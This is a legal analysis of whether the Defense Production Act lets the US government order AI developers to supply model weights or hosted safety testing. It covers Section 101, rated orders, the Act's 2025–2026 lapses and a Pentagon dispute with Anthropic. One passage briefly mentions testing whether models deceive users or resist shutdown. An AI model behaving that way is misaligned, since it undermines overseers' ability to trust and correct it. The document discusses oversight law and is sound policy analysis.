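# Using the Defense Production Act to obtain AI model weights or testing access

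## What the Defense Production Act lets the government order

The Defense Production Act (the Act) lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed it at least 53 times. Presidents have used it for purposes as different as producing missiles and delivering baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Act's main power to compel companies is Section 101, which lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.

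It is unsettled how far Section 101 applies to companies that build AI models. The government might want to use it to obtain a copy of a model's weights or to have the model tested on the developer's own computers.

### Weights and hosted testing

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models may have a trillion or more weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the weights, the software to load them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

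Developers that keep their weights private sell access to their models. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers the developer owns or rents, and the answer comes back. Hosted testing works the same way. Government testers query the model on the developer's systems, or the developer's staff run the tests for them, and the weights stay with the developer.

The usual reason for wanting model weights or hosted access is to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Hosted access is enough for much of this work. But developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so a test through the ordinary product measures the safeguards and the underlying ability together. A developer can avoid this by turning off the filters for testers or by giving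 them a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Ordinary customers do not normally get either, which matters when deciding what a company "supplies". With hosted access, the developer can also usually see what the testers ask, which is awkward if the questions draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

With a copy of the weights, the government could run its tests on a classified network, retrain the model to find out what a hostile user might get it to do, study its internal workings, and repeat all of this a year later. It would need its own engineers and suitable chips. The copy would also give thieves another target, and the developer would have no technical way to limit its use to testing. A developer could therefore reasonably accept weeks of hosted tests and still fight an order for the weights.

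### The surviving titles and the lost power to requisition

The original Act had seven titles, and three survive. Title I contains Section 101. Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to encourage companies to expand production. Under Title III the government could offer to pay a developer for testing capacity, but the developer could decline. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and several separate powers, including one to obtain information from businesses. That power might cover a developer's records about a model, which would give the government much less than the model itself or a chance to test it.

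Title II would have been the obvious tool for obtaining weights, because it let the government requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. Notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress formally repealed all four in 2009. The Act's long title still refers to authorizing "the requisitioning thereof", as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, the official compilation of the statute.

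Since then, the government has had to frame demands under the Act as orders or allocations (directions on how companies distribute or use what exists). A developer resisting a demand for weights could argue that the government was in effect reviving its Title II power to requisition property. That argument is not conclusive, because requisition takes a thing away from its owner, whereas a developer that hands over a copy still has the original. The government would also say that it had simply ordered a product.

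Congress narrowed Title I in 1953 as well. It kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally ended their use to control civilian markets, with an exception for serious shortages. Most later amendments broadened the Act. The 1950 definition of national defense covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. In 1991 it also added the word "services" to the allocation clause of Section 101, which had covered only materials and facilities. Anyone arguing that the clause covers hosted testing will probably rely on the 1991 change.

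### Three powers in one sentence

Section 101(a), headed *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, is a single sentence that gives the president three powers, each with its own verb.

The president may require that performance of chosen contracts or orders "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". This power presupposes that the company has, or will have, a contract with the government.

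The president may also "require acceptance and performance" of those orders by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance", so a company loses its ordinary freedom to refuse a customer. This wording supports a broad reading because the company need only be capable of the work, even if it doesn't already sell it. But the same sentence of the statute says that the president may require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which can support a narrower reading, in which the power to compel acceptance exists only to stop companies from evading the priority requirement.

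Finally, the president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" even without a purchase order, in the manner and on the conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

To obtain weights, the government would rely almost entirely on the second power. Priority matters when a factory can fill only some of its orders, but copying a file uses almost no capacity, so no other customer has to wait. Hosted testing is closer to the traditional case because it uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. When chips are short, the provider has to choose whose work to run first.

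The Act's text sets two limits. The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so an order for testing could bind a developer but could not force its engineers to do the work. Section 101(b) also forbids using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents this finding as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires it only for control of general distribution. An order for one copy of one model's weights would hardly count as controlling general distribution, so the government could probably place it without that finding.

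### How a rated order works

Agencies use Section 101 mostly through rated orders, which are ordinary purchases with a government rating on them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6*, part of the government's general purchasing rules, defines a rated order as a prime contract, subcontract or purchase order that supports an approved program and follows the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulation (the Commerce rules). *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, cites a Government Accountability Office count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 350,000 a year.

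Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, delegates the president's Section 101 powers to cabinet secretaries. They may generally use those powers only for programs that one of three secretaries has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military production and related activities, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other national defense programs. Tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack on the power grid, or with a biological weapon, would seem to fall under Homeland Security unless the Pentagon tied them to a military program.

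The executive order then divides the power among the secretaries by what the government wants to buy. Agriculture covers food, Energy covers energy, Health and Human Services covers health resources, Transportation covers civil transport, and Defense covers water. Commerce covers "all other materials, services, and facilities". An AI model fits none of the first five groups, so if the Act covers it at all, it falls to Commerce. Commerce need not place each order itself, because the executive order tells the secretaries to authorize other agencies to put ratings on their own purchases. A schedule attached to the Commerce rules lists the agencies with that authority.

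Next the buying agency chooses a rating level, either DO or DX. Under the Commerce rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. A short code after the level identifies the approved program but does not affect the order's priority. In the 2003 edition, A1 stands for military aircraft and A7 for defense electronics, so a contract for a radar set would be rated DO-A7 or DX-A7.

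A rated order displaces other work only as far as its delivery date requires. A developer with spare computing capacity could fill a rated order for testing without delaying other customers, but one already running at full capacity would have to delay unrated work, including work for its largest commercial clients.

A valid rated order needs four elements:

- the priority rating;
- a required delivery date or dates;
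- the signature of a person with authority to place rated orders, which certifies that the order complies with the rules;
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the Commerce rules.

The Commerce Department amended the rules in July 2024 but kept the wording of the signature and statement requirements almost unchanged, according to a May 2025 copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. Some emergency preparedness orders need an additional element. An agency with an approved program and delegated authority could add a rating to a testing contract with only a few lines of text. A letter that told a developer to cooperate with national defense, with no rating or delivery date, would not be a rated order.

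The supplier must accept or reject a DO order within fifteen working days and a DX order within ten (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). It must normally accept, though the Commerce rules list circumstances in which it must or may refuse.

A company that accepts a rated order must in turn place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, according to *Extension of priority ratings* in the June 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. This could matter a great deal for AI because many developers rent their computing power. A developer that needed more chips for a government test would presumably have to place a rated order with its cloud provider, which would then have to fill that order ahead of unrated ones.

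An agency or supplier that runs into trouble can ask the Commerce Department for help, which the rules call special priorities assistance. If two approved programs compete for the same limited resource, the secretaries responsible for them rank the programs by urgency. If the secretaries can't agree, they refer the dispute to the president through the White House security advisers.

### Whether the Act is in force

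The general power in Section 101 to give contracts priority, require companies to accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities is temporary. It expires on a date set in Section 717 of the Act, so Congress has to keep extending it. A few provisions are permanent, including the antitrust protection for certain voluntary industry agreements, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) mentions. The president's authority over domestic energy supplies in Section 101(c) is also permanent, because a separate 1975 law preserves it.

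That power lapsed on September 30, 2025. On November 12, the president signed H.R. 5371 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5371 Signed into Law*, 2025), which restored it until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense policy law extended it to September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill, then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

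As of December 7, 2026, Section 101 was still in force but due to expire in four days. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the preceding weekend without a funding deal, although one member of Congress expected both the funding bill and the defense policy bill to appear that day. Either bill could include another extension. The House version of the defense policy bill, which passed 216 to 212, would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

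A renewal could also narrow the power. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would likewise extend the Act to 2031. But it would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present, the president only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, concern about a new AI model's possible capabilities would not be enough until the president had declared an emergency that covered it.

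If the Act lapses again, rated orders already in place will survive, because Section 717(c) provides that expiry does not affect the performance of existing contracts and other obligations. Haynes Boone, writing about the 2025 lapse, adds that companies also keep their protection under Section 707, which shields them from damages when obeying a rated order delays their work for other customers. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one.

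The firm sees one possible way around this in framework contracts, which many agencies use to fix terms in advance and leave quantities and dates to later orders. If such a contract was rated before the lapse, the agency could "arguably" keep placing rated orders under it. An agency with a rated framework contract for model testing by December 11 could have a case for placing rated orders for more tests after that date, while an agency that had only discussed such a contract with the developer would have to wait for Congress to act.

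## Four views of how far the power reaches into AI companies

The only publicly known threat to use Section 101 against a developer of frontier AI models came on February 24, 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met executives of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and told them to accept the Pentagon's contract terms by 5 p.m. that Friday. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar a company from contracts over dangers such as sabotage or spying. Or he might invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without its usual restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat the same day. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, inferred from press reports that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which contains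 Section 101.

### What the Pentagon demanded

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

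In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

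The Pentagon was demanding a change to a contract. The software would have been the same with or without the two restrictions, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the Pentagon would also make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restraints learned in training, but he did not report that anyone had asked for this.

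Hegseth did not ask for a copy of the weights to examine, or for safety testing. The Pentagon already had much of what the government would seek through a testing order. Anthropic supplied each model to the department or to a prime contractor, and the department and its cloud providers tested it without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use. That is more than an ordinary customer gets, but having a model installed to answer questions is different from holding a copy that the government may retrain, take apart or keep.

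### How the dispute ended

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government issued no order under the Act, but Hegseth said in his announcement that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. He named no law requiring this.

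The formal designation of March 3 rested on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It left the government free to take any lawful action it could have taken before the announcements, presumably including an order under the Act. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the defense procurement statute it relied on.

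Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

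The designation is thus unlawful under one statute and, for now, lawful under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the page *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

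Anthropic's claims concerned the designation, so neither case settles how far Section 101 reaches. In the California case, however, the threat to use the Act counted against the government. Judge Lin reasoned that applying the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger a few days later.

There appears to be no published legal analysis of a Section 101 order for a copy of a model's weights. The main writers on the Act and AI have considered other uses, so what their views imply for weights must be inferred from the legal texts.

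### The broad reading

On the broad reading, Section 101 can compel a company to supply things it does not ordinarily supply, on conditions the government sets. James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, discussed this reading in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). He wrote that statements on the websites of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security "seem to take the view" that companies must accept new contracts, including for products they do not ordinarily make. Such statements do not have the force of a regulation. Baker thought the wording of Executive Order 13603 suggested the same view, because it delegates the power to require companies to accept contracts as well as to give them priority.

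The textual case rests on the word "capable" in the acceptance clause. A developer that stores its own weights is capable of copying them, so on this reading it would not matter that the developer had never sold a copy. The practical case is that in an emergency the country may need something that nobody yet sells, and a mobilization law confined to existing products would then be of little use.

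The Pentagon's threat implies the other part of the broad reading, which concerns conditions. Hegseth claimed that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", which did not require him to claim that Anthropic must make something new. Rozenshtein wrote that government lawyers might defend this by arguing that Claude without the two restrictions is the same model with the same weights, and that only the terms of sale differ. They could then rely on the priority power, or on the allocation power, which expressly lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favored the government on this point.

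The policy argument for letting the government control the terms is that the military cannot plan around a supplier that might object to a lawful operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticized Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But he was defending the designation rather than an order under the Act, and he also wrote that a company may "decline its business" with the government. A rated order normally takes that choice away. So someone can agree with the Pentagon about terms without accepting that it may force an unwilling supplier to sell.

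### The existing-supply reading

Under the existing-supply reading, Section 101 is a power to redirect what a company already supplies. This reading draws on the same paper by Baker, who considered it clear that companies must give priority to existing contracts but less clear that they must accept new ones, particularly for products they do not make. The statute refers to performance "under" contracts or orders, which suggests that a contract already exists. Its later words about requiring acceptance could cover any new order, or only new orders placed under existing contracts. Baker also found the Commerce rules ambiguous, because they generally require acceptance but seem to exempt items a company does not supply.

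Baker concluded that if Congress means to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein cites this passage to support the view that the text does not authorize such compulsion. Baker's own position is weaker, since he wrote that the language can be parsed "either way" and offered the sentence about clarity as advice to Congress on how to improve the Act. It is therefore safer to treat him as the source of the argument than as someone who holds the existing-supply reading.

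Rozenshtein cited the major questions doctrine as a reason for courts to insist on clear statutory authority. Under this doctrine, judges are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast power from ambiguous wording. He noted that the Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. He conceded that the argument is weaker here because Congress plainly authorized some compulsion in the Act, but he thought a demand would become harder to defend the further it moved from priority access to existing products.

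Baker also read the liability protection in Section 707 as covering contract claims but not tort claims, such as a suit by someone injured by a product. A company required to make something unfamiliar would face a greater risk of such suits. Defenders of the existing-supply reading could argue that Congress would probably have addressed tort liability if it had intended to require such work.

In the February dispute, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to argue that its restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that Claude without them was a product it did not offer. The same argument seems stronger for weights, because a developer that sells only hosted access can say it has never supplied a copy to anyone, whether or not its terms count as part of the product. A developer that already installs models on government systems would find that claim harder to make.

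Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side's argument in the February dispute was "a slam dunk", according to Rozenshtein. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Bullock's 2024 memorandum for the legal research institute LawAI, accepted that the text of Title I could support a broad range of actions on AI. Its extreme case was a partial licensing system, in which the government would steer scarce chips toward developers that met its requirements, or order the others to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous models. Bullock called that approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thought it unlikely, because recent administrations had hesitated to use the full power. An order for one copy of a model, or for a few weeks of tests, would be a far smaller step, but it would still raise the question of whether the developer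 supplies either of those things.

### The Act as a production statute

A third group of critics objects to using the Act to govern AI at all. Their arguments date mainly from the fall of 2023, when President Biden invoked the Act in Executive Order 14110 to make developers report on their models. That order, since rescinded, relied on the government's power to collect information, which is much milder than its power under Section 101.

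In his memorandum, Bullock quotes a short version of the objection, that the Act "is about production… not restriction", and attributes arguments of this kind to Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists. The strongest version is that the Act exists to get goods made and delivered when the country is short of them. A government worried about what an AI model might do faces no shortage and wants to supervise an industry, so it should ask Congress for a law with its own limits and procedures.

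The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, described the 2023 order as a response to broad social concerns, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, and contrasted these with the Act's purpose of ensuring the nation's defense. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* discussed the order alongside Biden's use of the Act against drug shortages, and argued that the two together should lead Congress to reconsider the Act's scope.

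Bullock thought the arguments he had seen against the 2023 order were "legally dubious". Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense, and a federal committee that coordinates use of the Act has listed terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the dangers the Act can address. Dangerous AI models could plausibly contribute to all three. Baker likewise concluded that the Act applies to AI, but he wanted Congress to update it before a crisis. He would reserve the allocation power for emergencies such as a war or a decisive foreign breakthrough.

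The critics have a stronger case on past practice. Bullock acknowledged that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its priority power to stimulate production of particular goods, not to prevent or regulate it. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using even its information power in peacetime could intrude inappropriately on American businesses.

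This view applies more easily to some orders than to others. A purchase of testing services, or of a copy of a model for a military network, restricts nothing on its face, so the critics would have to show that the government was using the purchase to supervise the developer. That would be easier to show if the government required the tests before a model could be released. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, asked whether the president could require vetting of new models. It shortlisted the Act as one of three possible authorities and dismissed the other two fairly quickly.

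Party loyalty does not fully explain the view. Rozenshtein pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's reporting rules overreach, and that a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the 2026 threat an overstep by the executive in a post the institute published. Rozenshtein shares some of this unease. He thinks Congress should decide what values are built into military AI, because the question is too important to settle under a Cold War production law.

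### The threat as the source of power

The fourth view is that the government may get what it wants without issuing an order. Baker observed that holding a power in reserve can sometimes give officials enough leverage to negotiate an agreement. His example was vaccine production in early 2021, when the Biden administration appeared to get most of what it sought by consulting companies and prioritizing some contracts, without invoking the allocation power.

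Rozenshtein applied the point to Anthropic, in harsher circumstances. He argued that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behavior, not a win in court, and that uncertainty about the law might even help Hegseth. A company in that position has to weigh the consequences of giving in against those of a fight it might lose.

The February dispute is weak evidence for this view. Anthropic did not give way. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. But the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein described those agreements as already made, so the threat to Anthropic probably did not produce them. Hegseth also made two threats at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the Act.

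The designation may well have been more frightening than an order under the Act, which would have kept Anthropic as a supplier to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the company's fear that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about the relationship. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government will have a second source of leverage over contract terms, whatever Section 101 allows. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, saying the ruling would put companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

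The government gained access through consultation in the months after the designation. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on its new Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later extended access to government partners. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model at about that time. This resembles what Baker described more than what Hegseth attempted, although nobody outside the talks can say how much the earlier threats influenced them.

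### Where the views part

For an order seeking weights or hosted tests, the disagreements come down to these points:

- whether weights and testing are among the things Section 101 covers, and whether checking a model for dangers counts as national defense;
- whether a developer may refuse an order for something it does not sell;
- who sets the price and the conditions of use if the developer must accept;
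- whether the allocation power lets the government avoid those limits;
- how far the orders of the COVID-19 pandemic support compelling a company to do unfamiliar work;
- whether a developer can realistically resist long enough for a court to decide.

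## Whether model weights and safety testing fall within the Act

The Act's definitions do not contain the words "software", "data" or "artificial intelligence". Software can still fall within the Act, since agencies regularly use their priority power to buy software and information technology services, as Rozenshtein notes. But a company that wants a contract has little reason to ask which definition covers its product, whereas a developer fighting an order for its weights would raise that question immediately.

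### Where the definitions matter

Section 101 uses the phrase "materials, services, and facilities" only for the allocation power. The powers to prioritize orders and to require their acceptance refer only to "contracts or orders". A government lawyer could therefore argue that these two powers cover a contract for model weights, whether or not weights are a material, service, or facility, as long as the president considers the contract necessary or appropriate for national defense.

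That argument is stronger for the president than for an agency. The Commerce Department's rules, in the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, limit the priority power to contracts for "industrial resources", meaning the materials, services and facilities that Executive Order 13603 leaves to the department. An agency placing an ordinary rated order therefore has to classify weights or testing as one of these. The president could remove this obstacle by amending the executive order.

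### Weights as a material

The Act's definition of materials, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply. It also covers "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of" those things.

The government's best argument is that weights are a product. Nothing in the definition requires a product to have physical form, and the list follows the word "includes", so it is not exhaustive. When a developer installs a model on a customer's systems, the customer orders, receives and uses it much like other software.

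If the model runs inside a military system, the government has a second argument, because the definition also covers "critical components". These include systems and test equipment essential to operating weapons, or to operating other equipment that the president identifies as essential to the national security strategy. This argument would not help an agency that wanted to examine a model the military doesn't use.

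A developer would answer that the neighboring words mostly describe physical goods, and that courts often interpret a general word in a list to match the words around it. Congress also dealt with information separately, which suggests it did not consider information a product. Mehra (*Executive Orders on AI*, Mercatus Center brief, 2025) argues more broadly that the Act's text and history confirm a focus on supply constraints and tangible needs. That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes technical information, or with routine rated orders for software.

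A model that the developer already delivers to customers seems to be a "product." The word fits less well when the developer has kept the weights on its own servers and sold only the model's answers, because a product is ordinarily something a company makes to supply to others. That case also raises the separate question of whether a company must fill an order for something it does not sell.

If weights are not a product, they may still count as a material because they are technical information, depending on what "ancillary" modifies. If it modifies only "services", then all technical information is a material, and weights easily qualify. If it also modifies "technical information", such information counts only when it helps someone use some other material. This narrower reading is more natural because the qualifying phrase follows both nouns. The broader reading would also make every technical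 trade secret in the economy a material.

On the narrower reading, the government would need to name the material that weights help people use. It could point to AI chips, which cannot produce answers without a model. But customers rent chips to run models, so the chips look ancillary to the weights. The phrase fits a model's documentation, test records and loading software much better than it fits the weights. If the weights themselves are a product, an order for them could probably include those items too.

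The government would have had a stronger case for coverage before August 2024. Until then, the Commerce rules defined an "item" as any material, article, product, "technical information, process, or service", and did not require the information to be ancillary to anything else. The Energy Department's parallel rule still uses this wording, according to the eCFR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) deleted the definition and copied in the Act's definitions of materials, services and facilities. The Commerce rules now use "item" only as another name for industrial resources.

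The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, described its changes as clarifications and said they did not alter the standards for placing rated orders. The government could therefore argue that the current definition is as broad as the old one. A developer could reply that the department removed the only words that plainly covered technical information on its own. The developer has the better argument on the current text, although the old definition is still evidence of how the department understood the Act for years.

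A developer might also argue that the Act does not cover weights because they are intellectual property, which customers may license but do not buy, and the Act's definitions do not list patents, copyrights, trade secrets or licenses. This objection is weak, because a copy of ordinary commercial software is a product even though it is licensed. Intellectual property rights matter more to what the government may do with a copy once it has one. A developer could argue somewhat more persuasively that Congress did not mean Section 101 to reach know-how, because the section omits the words "processes" and "technologies", which appear in the Act's definition of industrial resources.

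The president can designate any technology as a "critical technology" essential to national defense, and could presumably designate advanced AI. But a "critical technology item" means "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing" such a technology, so the government would still have to show that model weights are "materials."

### Hosted testing as a service

Hosted testing fits the Act's definitions more easily than model weights do. The Act defines services to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or critical technology item. The definition also covers such efforts for "other national defense programs and activities", a category Congress added in 2009.

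Running an evaluation takes effort from the developer, whose staff set up access and whose chips process the testers' requests. If the model is an industrial resource, testing is incidental to its development or use. If it is not, the 2009 category still covers the work, as long as the testing is part of a national defense program.

The main objection is that submitting to an examination is not performing a service. A restaurant that lets a health inspector into its kitchen, for example, is not providing the inspector with a service. The objection has some force against an order that only requires a developer to let government testers examine its model, but much less against an order for paid access to a model, which developers already sell, or for tests that the developer's own staff carry out.

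A request for a version without safety training may be harder to fit within the Act if the developer would have to retrain the model. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could describe the retraining as a service, because services include the "development" of a critical technology item. He doubts that courts would accept this, and thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product. If the developer already has a version without safety training from its own testing, the government could ask for access to that version instead.

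The government could also try to reach weights through the definition of services, by ordering the work of copying and delivering a file. But someone has to deliver every object, so this argument would make all goods services, and Congress would not have needed to define materials. A court would probably look at what the government wanted to receive, which is the file.

The remaining category, facilities, adds little, because model weights are not a facility on any reading. The category includes buildings and other improvements to land, and "services relating to the use of" them, but excludes farms, places of worship and private homes. A data center is a building, so an order for server time might qualify, which could matter for a cloud company that owns the data center but not the model.

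### Testing as national defense

The Act defines national defense to cover programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Testing a model for its ability to attack computer networks fits best under critical infrastructure protection. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health. An agency that learns which attacks a model can carry out against a power grid can tell the operators what to fix. The agency would not have to show that the attacker might be a terrorist.

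Mehra considers and rejects the argument that model weights are themselves critical infrastructure. The government does not need this argument for a safety test, because it would be testing the model as a threat to infrastructure, whereas the definition covers assets whose loss would badly harm the country.

The government can justify biological testing under the definition of homeland security. All four examples in that definition concern terrorism, and one is reducing the country's vulnerability to it, so a test of whether a model could help a terrorist produce a pathogen fits well. For tests that address accidents or attacks by a foreign state, the government could rely on emergency preparedness. The Commerce rules define a hazard to include "an accidental or man-caused event" and count "the conduct of research" among the ways to prepare for one.

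The Commerce rules already list approved programs for both kinds of test. Program N6 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear countermeasures, N7 covers critical infrastructure protection, and N5 covers domestic counterterrorism. The Department of Homeland Security can place rated orders for all three. The department might therefore claim that it needs no new finding before ordering tests, but that would depend on how broadly officials wrote the original findings.

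The Commerce rules could complicate biological testing because they bar agencies from using rated orders to obtain items related to developing biological warfare capabilities, unless the president or the Secretary of Defense has authorized the development. Testing a model to defend against the dangers it poses is not the same as developing a weapon. But if the government wanted to retrain a copy of the weights to find the most help the model could give a weapons maker, the model's developer could argue that the retrained copy was such a capability, so a cautious agency would get the authorization first.

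Other common safety tests are harder to fit within the Act's definition of national defense. To test whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, an agency would have to connect the test to infrastructure, an emergency, or a military system that uses the model. Tests for discrimination or political bias seem to fall outside the definition.

### Procurement or regulation

Even if a test's subject falls within the Act, the test might be an attempt to regulate the developer. Mehra proposes that an executive order on AI under the Act should have a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, address specific threats, and impose measures tied to tangible defense needs. The first requirement comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a different statute, the Procurement Act. According to Mehra, the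 court rejected the idea that a president may act under a broad statute merely because the result might be beneficial.

A contract to test what one model can do to power-grid software, with the results going to the officials who protect the grid, would probably meet all three requirements. The case would be weaker if the government sent the same order to every developer above some size and barred them from releasing a model until the model passed the test, because the government would then be using its position as a customer to run a licensing system.

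Mehra criticizes using the Act to govern AI but would allow some compulsory testing. The brief's examples of lawful mandates include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So Mehra may disagree only slightly with a government that wanted a narrow cyber test.

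Presidents have also stretched the Act's purpose further than a test for cyberattack capabilities would. During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure, and in 2022 President Biden used the Act to speed up baby formula production. Mehra considers both actions beyond the Act's scope. Grabow (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", though mainly as a cover for subsidies. This history makes it harder to call such a test an unusual use of the Act, but past overreach does not make a new order lawful.

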